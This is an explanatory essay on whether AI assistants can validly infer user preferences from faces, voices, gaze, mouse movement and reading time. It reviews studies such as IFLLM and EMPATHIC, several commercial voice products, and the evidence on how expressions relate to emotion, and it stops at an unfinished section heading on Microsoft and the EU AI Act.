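# Who gets misread when AI assistants infer preferences from nonverbal cues

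## How nonverbal reactions become preference data

The companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini need to know which replies people prefer. They can ask for *explicit feedback*, which is a deliberate judgement of a reply, such as a rating, a choice between two replies or a written correction, but few people give it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 1–3% of users for buttons such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

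Nearly everyone reacts in some way, and a system can record reactions without interrupting anyone for a rating. *Implicit feedback* is any behaviour that a system treats as evidence of preference although the user did not intend it as a judgement. It includes clicks, follow-up messages and *nonverbal feedback*, which comes through the face, voice, gaze, posture, mouse movement and timing. But a smile, a long pause or a flat tone may mean one thing from one user and something else from a user who grew up in another culture, is autistic, is eighty years old or has a condition that stiffens the face. An assistant that interprets these cues the same way for everyone could serve some users worse.

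### One user, one reply

Suppose that Ines, with her laptop's camera and microphone on, asks an assistant how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The assistant tells her, then adds two minutes on the bacteria that cause food poisoning. Ines smiles. If the assistant learns from nonverbal feedback, the smile goes through four steps:

1. The camera and microphone produce sensor data: images of Ines's face, a sound recording, the times at which things happened.
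2. Software turns the data into an estimated reaction, for example "positive, 0.7".
3. The system turns the estimate into a preference label: Ines liked this reply, or liked it more than an earlier, shorter one.
4. The assistant changes what it does next. Ines's next question also gets a long answer.

The number in step 2 is already ambiguous. It could mean that the reaction was fairly strong and positive, or that the software estimates a 70% chance of a positive reaction of unknown strength. A yes-or-no label in step 3 removes this distinction and any uncertainty the software recorded.

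Step 4 can be *personalization*, which means changing an assistant's behaviour for one user based on what it has inferred about that user, such as giving a longer answer to Ines alone. Developers can also use the label to train a *reward model*, which predicts how much a person would prefer a reply and which they use to train or steer an assistant. A common training example consists of a question, two replies and a mark on the preferred one. Training adjusts the reward model until the marked replies tend to get the higher scores.

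A smile can supply that mark directly, but then the designer has assumed what smiles mean. Developers can instead collect reactions and explicit ratings from the same people and train the reward model to match one to the other. Chang and colleagues did this with IFLLM, their dataset of mouse and eye movements. This is an improvement because the meaning of a reaction is learned from data, but the data covers only the people who took part.

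In both arrangements, the result is only as good as the signal's *validity*. A signal is valid to the degree that it measures what the system uses it to measure, which here is a user's preference.

### What each channel records

A *channel* is one source of nonverbal feedback, such as the face or the voice. Inferring liking from a physical measurement requires a separate assumption for each channel.

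| Channel | What the system records | Assumption that links it to liking |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Camera images, which facial expression recognition software converts into emotion labels or scores | People smile at replies they like and frown at replies they dislike |
| Voice | Pitch, loudness, pace, pauses | A warm or lively tone means satisfaction, a tense one means annoyance |
| Gaze | The estimated point on the screen where the eyes rest | People look longer at what they value |
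| Mouse | Pointer position and scrolling | The pointer follows attention, and attention follows interest |
| Reading time | Seconds spent on a reply, and how far into it the user got | People read good replies for longer and to the end |

MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026) describes a Meta patent for a device that would transcribe a person's speech and also analyse tone, pace, pauses and breathing. This is a patent and not a product, but it suggests how much a microphone can pick up besides words and tone.

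Gaze and mouse movements are recorded in finer detail than most users would probably guess. The website that Chang and colleagues built tracked gaze with an ordinary webcam. About every tenth of a second, it logged the gaze position, the mouse position and the character of text the user was looking at. Each user first had to hold their head inside a box on the screen while the software calibrated itself. The pointer followed the eyes closely in long replies, where readers must scroll, but only loosely in short ones, so the mouse data partly reflect the size of the text box.

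The most explicit assumption concerns reading time. The same researchers built their features on the idea that users who like a response tend to spend more time reading it in full. This is plausible on average, but a person might also read a paragraph three times because it is confusing, or get the one number they wanted from the first line and leave happy. The readers in IFLLM also varied a great deal. Some read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and turned back, and some barely read the reply.

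### From expression to emotion, and from emotion to preference

For faces and voices, steps 2 and 3 usually contain two inferences that are easy to mistake for one, though either can be wrong when the other is right. The first is from an expression to an emotion (Ines's mouth moved in a certain way, so she is pleased), and the second is from the emotion to a preference (she is pleased, so she wants more replies like this one).

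People usually argue about the link from expression to emotion. Software can identify and score a smile, but whether the score reveals what the person feels is a separate question, as INDIA New England News' *Can AI Really Read Human Emotions?* (2026) notes in covering an analysis from Northeastern University. Even professional actors differed widely in how they portrayed the same emotion, according to a 2021 study by Le Mau and colleagues that Nuance Labs cites in *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026).

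Even when software identifies an emotion correctly, a score such as "positive, 0.7" doesn't identify what the user is reacting to. It may be the news in the reply, the delay before it, or a child who has just walked into the room. A user who learns that a flight has been cancelled will be annoyed even if the reply was correct and prompt, and would not have preferred being told falsely that it was still running. A joke that misses the question can amuse a user who then has to ask again.

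Most research on nonverbal signals tests the link from expression to emotion. A study showing that software identifies anger accurately in some group doesn't establish whether that group's anger indicates which replies they want. Errors also accumulate across the two inferences, from expression to emotion and from emotion to preference. If each is right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent and symmetric, the final like-or-dislike label is right only 68% of the time.

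Systems that use mouse movement or reading time mostly infer preferences without first inferring emotion, for example by converting seconds on a page directly into a preference label. Objections to emotion recognition therefore do not automatically apply to these systems, but they still require evidence that the behaviour tracks preference, and not only for the average user.

### Four kinds of misreading

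A *missing signal* is a channel that yields no usable data for a user, such as the face channel when someone keeps tape over the webcam. How the system fills the gap matters, because if it stores the blank as "neutral", it records the user as lukewarm about every reply.

A *weak signal* matches the person's actual preference but is too small or too variable for the system to read reliably. For example, a man who is delighted with a recipe might lift one corner of his mouth for half a second. Hardware and software limits can make such signals even harder to read. Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, for developers building on Gemini's spoken-conversation models, lists a maximum video rate of one frame per second, so a smile that short can fall between two frames.

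With a *shifted baseline*, the system mistakes a person's resting face, voice or pace for a reaction. A woman whose mouth turns down at rest looks displeased with every reply, even before she reads it.

A *reversed signal* is a reaction that means the opposite of what the system infers from it. Ines's smile was one, because she had wanted a number, got a lecture, and smiled to be polite.

These differences matter because a remedy for one misreading can make another worse. More data will eventually reveal the preferences of the man with the weak signal, since small reactions in a consistent direction add up, but more of Ines's polite smiles will only make the system more confident in the wrong label. The woman's downturned mouth is harmless if the system compares her reactions only with one another, but a serious problem if it compares them with other people's. The same user can also be easy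 to read in one channel and impossible to read in another.

### Learning about one user or from all of them

If Ines's smile affects only her own assistant, a misreading harms only her. She gets long answers, but she may notice and tell the assistant to stop. If the developer instead pools reactions from many users to train one reward model, and uses it to shape the assistant that everybody gets, her polite smile slightly increases the chance that strangers get longer answers, and she has no way to see or undo that effect.

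A model trained on pooled data also gives each reaction roughly the meaning it has for most users. If most people who linger over a reply like it, the model learns that lingering means liking, and applies this to the minority who linger because they are confused. Frequent users also have more influence on what the model learns. In Chang and colleagues' data, 27 people completed 80% of the tasks.

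The two designs overlap. Even an assistant that adapts only to Ines needs software to turn her face into "positive, 0.7", and that software was trained on other people's faces. A system that adapts to one person in step 4 can therefore still misread that person in step 2, where it relies on pooled data.

### Assistants on sale in late 2026

Many products on the market do not learn in either sense. As of early December 2026, Google, OpenAI and Nuance Labs all offer assistants that respond to the user's voice or timing during a conversation. None of the three describes the user's reactions as a lasting record of what that user likes. Companies need not publish everything they do with data, so product documentation is weak evidence that no such record exists, but it is the best public guide to how much of the four-step chain is in commercial use.

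Google makes the most direct claims about tone. In *5 ways to have more natural conversations with Gemini*, Sun (2025) announced an update to Gemini Live, the spoken mode of the Gemini app, that improved how it interprets elements of speech such as rhythm and intonation. In *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, Wu and Ding (2026) wrote that a newer model is better at recognizing pitch and pace in customer-service use, and at adjusting its response when users express frustration or confusion. Developers can also turn on affective dialog at the start of a session, a setting that Google says adapts Gemini's response style to the expression and tone of the input.

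It is less clear which models now do this. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* requires the setting only for an older Gemini 2.5 model and excludes Gemini 3.8 Live, which Ouyang and Jaganathan (2026) launched in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*. The newer model may respond to tone without the setting, or it may lack the feature. Either way, Google describes a response within the conversation and does not mention learning from the reaction. As for pooled training, ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reported in April that Google does not use audio or Gemini Live video to improve its services unless the user turns that on. Google's privacy hub still listed a control for this in late October.

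ChatGPT's voice mode uses timing as a cue. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a model that listens and speaks at once and decides many times a second whether to talk, wait or interrupt. It also follows changes in pace, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). Here a pause is evidence of whose turn it is rather than of an emotion or preference, but the system can still misread it. OpenAI's previous voice mode used silence to detect the end of a turn, so a brief pause for thought could trigger an interruption. The language-teaching company Speak found that the new model interrupted its learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* still warns that long pauses may trigger a reply.

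The current version of ChatGPT's voice mode, GPT-Live-1.1, takes no video. An older version that does, Advanced, retires on December 11, 2026, after which voice mode will have no live view of the user's face. Live can use ChatGPT's memory, but OpenAI does not describe that memory as drawing on tone. OpenAI trains models on audio clips only from users who choose to share them, but it may train on transcripts under a broader setting. Transcripts lose most of the tone, so when users share only transcripts, most of their nonverbal feedback is lost before any data is pooled.

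Nuance Labs released Emma, an AI character with a face and a voice, in November 2026. The company treats gaze as a turn-taking signal and reports that the timing of its model's replies overlaps human timing 89% of the time, against 35% for the next closest system. The comparison uses 1,785 questions from the company's own recorded conversations, so it measures the model against how those speakers behaved, not against how the person talking to Emma prefers to talk. The company designed Emma's character, partly through work with an actress, and advertises its consistency. When describing what sets Emma apart, the company mentions responding in the moment but not learning from a user's reactions.

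A Chinese tutoring product comes closer to the full chain. *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026), from the business outlet Yicai (第一财经), describes a reporter's trial of a learning agent at the 2026 World AI Conference. The agent's makers want it to use the student's mood and understanding, along with memory of earlier lessons, to decide how to teach, changing its wording and pace to suit. If that memory includes how the student reacted as well as what the lesson covered, this is personalization from nonverbal feedback, and a misread sigh in one lesson could alter the next. The reporter also noticed that noise in the exhibition hall and the speaker's passing state affected how reliably the products on show recognized emotion.

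## The case for learning from nonverbal reactions

Few assistants on sale advertise that they learn from how users react to them. The case for doing so begins with the fact that developers otherwise learn little about what most users want. Out of a thousand people who try an assistant, perhaps ten to thirty press a rating button, and the rest may want something different. Asking for ratings more often is a poor remedy. *Do You (Dis)agree With Me?* (Selim, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that frequent requests for feedback frustrate people, interrupt what they are doing and lower their trust in the system.

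Ratings are also coarse. A thumbs-down applies to a whole reply, whether the reader objected to one wrong date or to all eight paragraphs. But a record of the same person's reading shows roughly where they slowed down and where they gave up. Raters also may not distinguish much between replies. When Chang and colleagues asked workers to score single replies from 1 to 5, the workers rarely changed their score within a session.

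Nonverbal reactions, by contrast, are plentiful. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that people already scowl at robot vacuums and raise their eyebrows at cruise control, so a machine could learn from these reactions "at no cost to the human". The researchers expected reactions to carry less information than deliberate judgements, and perhaps to be harder to interpret.

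But an assistant can make up for a lot of noise by observing many reactions. Suppose it guesses from each of Ines's reactions whether she prefers short or long answers, and each guess is right 64% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority of 25 guesses is right about 93% of the time. This works only if most misreadings are random, and misreadings of Ines's polite smiles are not.

Learning from reactions may also be fairer. A developer who trains only on ratings lets the small, self-selected group of people who rate decide what everybody gets. People who never rate still read, pause and frown, so learning from their reactions could give them a say.

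### Training agents with faces

Researchers tried the idea on simple agents well before they tried it on chat assistants. In 2016, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton published work on "face valuing", in which an agent learned from a user's facial expressions. According to Cui and colleagues, the agent learned to estimate how well things were going from the user's face and its own actions, without considering the state of the task. Its training signal was negative feedback that the user gave by hand. Later projects linked facial expressions to reward in other ways. Arakawa and colleagues, for example, used a ready-made emotion classifier and a fixed rule that converted each emotion into feedback.

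In both projects, the researchers asked participants to teach with their faces, which made the expressions closer to explicit feedback. EMPATHIC dropped that instruction and told its 17 participants only that the study was recording their reactions for research. They watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, which gave them a reason to care.

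A neural network then learned to predict the reward from head and facial movements around each event, including those shortly afterwards, since people often react late. It used no emotion labels, so the design tests only whether the face shows how good or bad the outcome was, without inferring emotion from expression.

Before building the network, six of the researchers watched the recordings with coloured masks over the taxi's objects and tried to rank the three kinds of object by value. They averaged 0.21 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is the average result of guessing. Five of the six beat guessing, but only one did so convincingly, scoring 0.57. This suggests that the faces held some information about the ranking, but that people looking for it often missed it.

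The trained network did well enough to rank events from recorded faces and to improve the taxi's driving from live ones. The researchers also used it to evaluate a robot that sorted cans, a task the network wasn't trained on. This is good evidence that reactions can guide learning when the experimenter has fixed what the viewer wants, but with a chat assistant, what the user wants is unknown. Cui and colleagues expected a single network to be useful for everyone, but hypothesized that training on specific users would work better and might protect underserved populations from biased data.

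Chang and colleagues cite separate work in 2025 by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues and by Papadopoulos on using gaze to improve reward models for language models. Lopez-Cardona's group also used specialized eye trackers in a laboratory to record people's gaze on chatbot replies. These trackers produce clean recordings, but few people own them, so Chang and colleagues used webcams.

### Predicting preferences from reading behaviour

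IFLLM is a more direct test of whether nonverbal behaviour reveals which reply a person prefers. It contains 1,336 items from 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks. Workers chose topics they wanted to know more about and asked at least three questions about each. They saw one reply at a time in 641 items, and in the other 695 they saw replies from two language models side by side and said which they preferred.

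These choices were very hard to predict from the text alone. Every text-based model the researchers trained was right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and larger models did no better. The replies came from capable systems and rarely contained errors that a newcomer to the topic would notice, so the text offered few clues about which one a given reader would like.

The researchers then gave a summary of each worker's behaviour to a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many small decision trees. The summary covered how long the worker's gaze and pointer stayed on each reply, excluding time spent typing or answering the researchers' questions. It also covered the furthest character the worker reached and where in the reply they were at different stages of the session. Another input was the share of time the worker's head stayed inside the box on the screen.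 This mainly indicates how reliable the gaze data is, since the estimates get worse when the head leaves the box.

Time spent was among the most useful inputs for predicting workers' preferences, and behaviour mattered more than reply length, which is usually a strong predictor. The further workers read into a reply, the more likely they were to prefer it, though the effect levelled off among those who had read very little or a great deal.

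| Source of the preference labels | Correct on 695 pairs | Score gain after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, no mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, no gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| Workers' stated choices | – | 0.11 |

The rise from 55.5% to 64.2% is about 60 more correct predictions out of 695. That is a real improvement on a hard problem, but 64.2% is probably slightly too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful inputs using all the data, including the pairs on which they later tested the model. Without this selection, the random forest was right 60.7% of the time. They also describe splitting the data between training and testing by question, not by worker. If the same workers appeared in both, the result is weaker evidence of how well the model would work on new people.

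Telling the model who the worker was did not help, but this is only weak evidence that reactions mean much the same thing from everyone. The model received identity labels for only the five most active workers. And a label can't help it predict whether Ines prefers the left or the right reply unless it also learns what her reactions mean, for example that she lingers when she is confused. Learning that takes many examples from Ines.

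### Why the mouse trained better models than the eyes

Developers ultimately want better replies, so Chang and colleagues used each set of labels to train eight small language models with direct preference optimization, a method that makes the preferred reply more probable and the rejected one less so. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the trained models' answers to 300 test questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The last column of the table gives the average gain over the same models before this training.

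Labels based on mouse data alone produced the largest gain, even though adding gaze had made the predictions slightly more accurate. Scrolling probably explains much of this, because it shows how far a reader has got through a long reply, whether or not they intend it to. The gain from mouse data grew with reply length, from 0.22 points for short replies to 0.43 for long ones. Webcam gaze is noisier, and the researchers suspect that the model with both sources learned some of that noise, which made the longer answers worse.

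The study's instructions may also have made mouse movements look more informative than they usually are, because they encouraged workers to move the mouse to wherever they were looking. Someone at home might leave the pointer in a corner, or read on a phone, which has no pointer. It is unclear how much of the gain would remain in those cases.

More surprisingly, labels inferred from mouse movements trained better models than the workers' stated choices did. This doesn't show that watching people works better than asking them, because the random forest learned what the movements mean from those same choices. Its predictions also came with a degree of confidence, which let the training emphasize the clearest cases, whereas a worker's choice was simply left or right. A language model judged the replies on general quality, so the result shows better replies on average, not a closer fit to any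 one person's taste.

This kind of reward model also needs a person's behaviour as input, so it cannot score a reply that nobody has read. Each new round of training requires showing new replies to people and watching them again.

### Detecting disagreement from gaze and face

Selim and colleagues tested whether a system can detect from someone's eyes and face that they think an AI's output is wrong. Thirty participants looked at 154 photographs, each with a caption that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. Half of the captions contained one wrong word, such as "cow" for "dog". Participants clicked agree or disagree, usually within a few seconds, while a laboratory eye tracker and a camera recorded them. The researchers then tried to predict each click from the recordings. The clicks express judgements of correctness, which are narrower than preferences, but like IFLLM, the method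 doesn't need to label an emotion first.

Facial data did not help here. Models that used only facial data scored 50%, the same as guessing, when the researchers trained them on some participants and tested them on others, and 52% when they trained a separate model for each person. Adding facial data to the gaze data made predictions worse. When the researchers watched the videos, they found that most participants had kept a neutral face throughout. They attribute the result to the mildness of the errors and to their own methods, and still think facial cues could help in other settings. They may be right, but one-word errors like those in the study are fairly typical of what people encounter when they use an assistant.

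Gaze did better, with one general model reaching 57% and models for individual participants averaging 68.4%, with a range of 59% to 90%. The 68.4% average is inflated because the researchers tried nine combinations of gaze measurements and time windows for each participant and reported the best. With only about 136 usable trials per person, some combinations will look good by luck. When everyone's personal model used the same combination, the best average was 63.1%, which is still about six points above the general model, rather than eleven.

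Selim and colleagues do not think these results justify constant monitoring in real products, given the loss of privacy and comfort. This qualifies the promise that learning from reactions places no burden on users, who make no extra effort but would be on camera all day.

### Hume AI's claim

Hume AI, a company that the psychologist Alan Cowen founded in 2021, has sold this idea commercially. Its *Emotional intelligence for any application*, an older, undated product page, advertises a voice interface that "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". In a promotional post from the period of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models, the company quoted Cowen as saying that an AI could learn a person's preferences from the frustration or confusion in their voice, and reported over a million conversations through the interface. Hume AI's researchers have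 also compared emotional expression in the United States and Japan.

That would cover every step from reaction to changed behaviour, at scale. But neither text reports a measure of the learning, such as satisfaction before and after. The closest figure on the product page comes from a model that judged the quality of customer-support calls. It made 2.8 times fewer errors when it used the voice than when it used words alone. This supports the idea that tone adds information about how a call went, but it doesn't show that an assistant improved by listening to its users.

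Hume AI's *About* now describes the company as a supplier of data and evaluation for other developers' voice AI. Releasebot's *Hume Release Notes* (2026) lists its recent launches, including October tools that score emotional expression in voices and faces, and a November tool that answers questions about a recording, such as whether a caller sounds frustrated. According to Hume AI's *Audio Decisions API*, an answer of 0.7 from the November tool means that an estimated 70% of human raters would say yes. The score therefore predicts how listeners would judge the caller and doesn't take the caller's own view into account.

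Hume AI suggests that developers use live scores to adapt a voice agent's next response, tone or pace within a conversation. It also proposes using the November tool's answers to train voice models, and advises customers to check those answers against representative human ratings. The launch announcements do not repeat the older promise to learn from users' reactions. Hume charges for these measurements, so it earns more if developers believe that expression reveals what customers want. The older promise deserves about as much weight as any other advertisement without a published test.

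### Whose preferences the averages cover

The fairness argument holds only if a system can interpret the reactions of people who never rate. IFLLM gives some idea of how many people may be excluded. To take part, workers needed a webcam setup that passed a 70% accuracy check on gaze, and the paper does not report how many failed. Of the 83 workers who completed tasks, 39 fell below a threshold either for keeping their gaze on the replies or for how far into the text it reached. The researchers also read workers' summaries of their conversations and removed 24 people whose summaries were weak or noncommittal.

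Those removals took out 9.4% of the tasks but 29% of the people. Many of these people were probably careless, and checking the summaries by hand was a sensible way to avoid excluding someone because the webcam tracked them badly. Still, the 64% figure applies only to people whom the equipment could follow and who worked in the expected way, while a commercial assistant would have to deal with everyone else too.

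Chang and colleagues asked workers for demographic details and education level, but did not break accuracy down by group in the main results or the appendix. Selim and colleagues' participants had an average age of 26, and all had normal or corrected vision. The wide spread between individuals shows that some people are much easier to read than others, but a sample of thirty is too small to show which kinds of people are easier to read.

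Average accuracy can hide a group of users for whom learning from nonverbal reactions makes predictions worse. If accuracy were 66% for 85% of users and 53% for the other 15%, the overall figure would still be 64%, but the smaller group would be better off with the text-only model, which is 55% accurate. IFLLM, EMPATHIC and the disagreement study were not designed to test whether such a group exists.

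## The case against inferring preferences from faces and voices

Sceptics think faces and voices are poor evidence of preference for nearly everyone, not just for a minority of users hidden by an average. They argue that expressions are weak evidence of what people feel, and that feelings are weak evidence of which replies people want. Most of the measurements behind this argument are of faces, so the figures below may not apply to voices.

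### How often people make the expected face

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It examined whether people make the face that most of us expect, such as a scowl in anger, and whether that face appears only with that emotion. Its main figures came from an early version of a meta-analysis of 76 studies and 4,487 people. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes. The correlation between the intensity of the face and the measured emotion was 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

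The published version, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), gave similar results. The complete expected expression accompanied the emotion in about one episode in eight (an average co-occurrence of 0.13). Counting partial expressions raised the average to 0.23. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and the intensity of the expression was 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

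With a correlation of 0.30, an assistant that only has to say whether a user feels an emotion more or less strongly than usual would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rough calculation assumes that both measures follow a bell curve, in which case the probability of being right is ½ + arcsin(0.30)/π.

Developers also need to know how often the same face appears without the emotion, and most studies do not report this. People scowl in anger, but also in confusion or concentration. Suppose that one reply in ten annoys a user, who scowls at 22% of the annoying replies and at 5% of the others. Over 1,000 replies, the user scowls 22 times in annoyance and 45 times for other reasons, so a system that treats every scowl as a complaint is wrong about two times out of three. The 5% is a guess, and the early meta-analysis had too little data for a better estimate.

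Smiles are also an unreliable guide to happiness. Many people regard the Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a mark of real happiness, but in two studies that Barrett and colleagues describe, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 judo fighters smiled this way after winning a match. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. Someone alone with a laptop has no audience, which may be one reason most participants in Selim and colleagues' caption study kept a neutral face.

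Defenders such as Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) interpret the same numbers differently. In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, they point out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that faces and feelings are connected, but it is a poor basis for deciding what one person felt about one reply.

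Imperfect measurement probably explains some of the weak correlation too. No objective test can identify an emotion, so researchers mostly rely on what participants say they felt, and noise in those reports lowers the measured correlation. If the reports had a reliability of 0.7 and the scoring of faces 0.8, the underlying correlation would be about 0.40. A commercial system's face scores would also be noisy, so its correlation with what people felt would still be below 0.40.

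*Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a study of competitive tennis matches, offers the defenders better evidence. The intensity of what players felt and what they showed correlated at 0.58 for positive emotions after won points and 0.64 for negative emotions after lost ones, or about 70–72% accuracy by the same rough conversion. These correlations compare each player's reactions with that player's other reactions, so differences in how expressive players naturally are don't lower them. The match also mattered more to the players than most of an assistant's replies matter to users.

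### A frown at a good answer and a laugh at a bad one

Even if software identifies Ines's feelings correctly, the system can still misjudge her preferences. Suppose she asks an assistant why her mortgage payments barely reduce the loan in the early years. The explanation is exactly what she needed, but she frowns throughout because the arithmetic is hard. The software detects mental strain, and the system records it as a complaint. Later she asks for a toast for her grandmother's birthday, and the draft mistakenly congratulates the grandmother on retiring from the navy. Ines laughs at the mistake and writes the toast herself, but the system records her amusement as approval.

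The software identified the emotion correctly both times, but the system still inferred the wrong preference. A longer record of her face would not help much, because her face doesn't show whether the strain came from the subject matter or from a badly written answer. The system would need information about what she was trying to do and whether she managed it.

One experiment tests whether preferences can be inferred from faces, because the researchers could be fairly sure what the participants wanted. As Barrett and colleagues describe it, the psychologist Pamela Cole promised preschool children a gift for completing a task. The children then received a beautifully wrapped package with something disappointing inside, such as a broken pair of cheap sunglasses. They smiled and said thank you to the smiling adult who had given it to them. A system that tracked only their mouths would have recorded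 that they liked the gift. But the children often showed their disappointment by looking down, slumping their shoulders and making negative remarks about the object.

The children were following a *display rule*, a learned social norm about when to show, hide, soften or exaggerate an emotion. It is unclear how far people extend such politeness to software, but they probably show more of it to a talking character with a face, like Nuance Labs' Emma, than to a text box.

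The sceptics have no figure for the link between emotion and preference comparable to the 0.30 for expression and emotion. Neither Barrett and colleagues nor Durán and Fernández-Dols set out to measure it. Defenders can cite the EMPATHIC taxi experiment, but its pay scheme ensured that all participants wanted the same thing. If feelings match preferences 75% of the time and the errors are independent, 60% accuracy in reading feelings becomes about 55% accuracy in inferring preferences.

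### What accuracy on photographs measures

Facial expression recognition software often scores far above 60% in published tests, but those tests usually don't measure how well it infers hidden states, such as felt emotion or engagement. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as recognizing the expression a person displays and treats inferring hidden states as a separate problem. In the major test collections, annotators label the behaviour they can see, so a score of 90% means that the software matches the annotators' labels 90% of the time.

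*Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) reports that two-thirds of face-perception studies in psychology and neuroscience between 2000 and 2020 used pictures from just four sources. Most of those pictures were posed, so the people in them may have felt nothing in particular. For some, the photographers told people how to arrange their faces (wrinkle the nose, let the lips part) without naming an emotion.

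Dawel and colleagues had 16 people rate samples of such pictures from the four most used databases, on a scale from −7 (completely fake) to +7 (completely genuine). On average across the databases, 72% of the disgusted faces, 68% of the angry ones and 60% of the fearful ones scored below zero, compared with only 7% of the happy ones. The researchers suggest that posed smiles look more genuine than other posed expressions partly because people smile so often and can easily control the muscles involved. This is awkward for an assistant, because people also smile to be polite.

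Posed faces are also more uniform than real reactions. When Barrett and colleagues compared studies of the two, posed faces matched the expected patterns more reliably, perhaps because people who pose show what they believe an angry or frightened face looks like. Giving people a detailed situation to act out restores some of the variety. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, Le Mau and colleagues found that actors portrayed only three of 13 emotion categories (fear, happiness and surprise) with even moderate consistency.

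The choice of pictures can reverse a result. Dawel and colleagues describe a 1970s study in which LaRusso asked people to judge from someone's expression whether that person expected an electric shock. People with paranoid schizophrenia did worse than a comparison group on posed expressions but better on spontaneous ones. A ranking of software based on posed photographs could be just as misleading.

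Many newer collections use photographs from the web instead, but this doesn't guarantee that software trained on them will work elsewhere. In *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026) trained three leading models on each of three web collections and tested each trained version on all three collections. The table gives the accuracy of the strongest model, POSTER++, which chose among six emotions and "neutral".

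| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 67% | 75% | 54% |
| RAF-DB | 49% | 92% | 52% |
| ExpW | 42% | 77% | 73% |

Part of the drop from 92% to about 50% in the middle row arises because RAF-DB is an easier test. A fairer comparison, within each column, shows that training on a different collection lowered scores by 15 to 25 percentage points. Jamróz and colleagues attribute the differences partly to labelling, since each collection's creators had their own conventions. They also suspect that happy and neutral faces dominate the collections because people upload those most often. A webcam image of somebody reading about mortgages differs from these photographs even more than the collections differ from one another.

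The three models are specialized systems, and newer general-purpose models may transfer better. But even closer agreement with annotators would not show what the person in the picture felt. Training on users' own judgements avoids this problem, but the face-only models that Selim and colleagues trained that way did no better than chance on new people.

### When averaging helps

Defenders also reply, more generally, that ratings are flawed too, and that even a weak signal becomes useful when a system averages it over many interactions. Barrett and colleagues accept something close to the second point. They suggest that combining many features, including weak ones, might identify emotions better, particularly if the analysis is specific to each person.

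Averaging improves accuracy if single guesses are right more than 50% of the time and reduces it if they are right less often than that. The table shows how often a majority vote correctly identifies whether a user prefers short or long answers, assuming the errors are independent.

| Reactions counted | Each guess right 55% of the time | Each guess right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
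| 25 | 69% | 31% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 401 | 98% | 2% |

The 55% column supports the defenders' argument, but the 45% column could describe someone who smiles slightly more often at unwanted replies than at welcome ones. The developer can't tell from reactions alone which column a user belongs in, so at some point they have to ask the user.

Averaging a user's reactions works best for stable preferences, such as length or formality, that the user has had hundreds of chances to react to. It can't determine whether a single birthday toast was good. It also fails when the same cause produces the same error each time. If a student frowns in concentration whenever they read detailed explanations, the system will learn to stop giving them, even though they were helping.

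Reactions aren't a safe replacement for ratings, even though ratings have flaws. Users can usually change a rating they entered by mistake, but they can't correct a misleading frown if they don't know it was counted.

### Penalties for expressing oneself differently

Some people's expressions differ consistently from those the software was trained on. In an article in the journal *Autism*, Amelia Katirai argues that this makes emotion recognition at work especially risky for autistic people. A system built on typical expressions judges everyone by them, so a worker whose face or tone doesn't fit may appear bored or unfriendly while doing the job well. The worker can accept the low score or spend the day performing the expected expressions. High average accuracy doesn't remove this risk if the system misreads the same few people every day.

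According to Nagy (2022), in *Autism and the Making of Emotion AI*, developers of facial emotion recognition repeatedly used autism as a showcase application, a source of ideas about how to make emotion computable, and a testbed. The resulting technology may nevertheless penalize autistic people.

How much harm a misreading does depends on what happens next. *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace* (Boyd and Andalibi, 2023) therefore examines the actions that proposed systems take or prompt, as well as their data and outputs. A consumer assistant that misreads a face will usually just give a worse answer, and the user can turn off the camera. The pressure to perform emotions could still carry over to consumer assistants if people learn that smiling gets them better replies.

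Defenders can answer that human managers misread faces too, and that developers could collect more varied training data. More data should help if members of a group share a recognizable pattern, but it will help much less if they differ from one another or if annotators judge the added faces by the same expectations as before.

### Microsoft's withdrawal and the EU's AI Act

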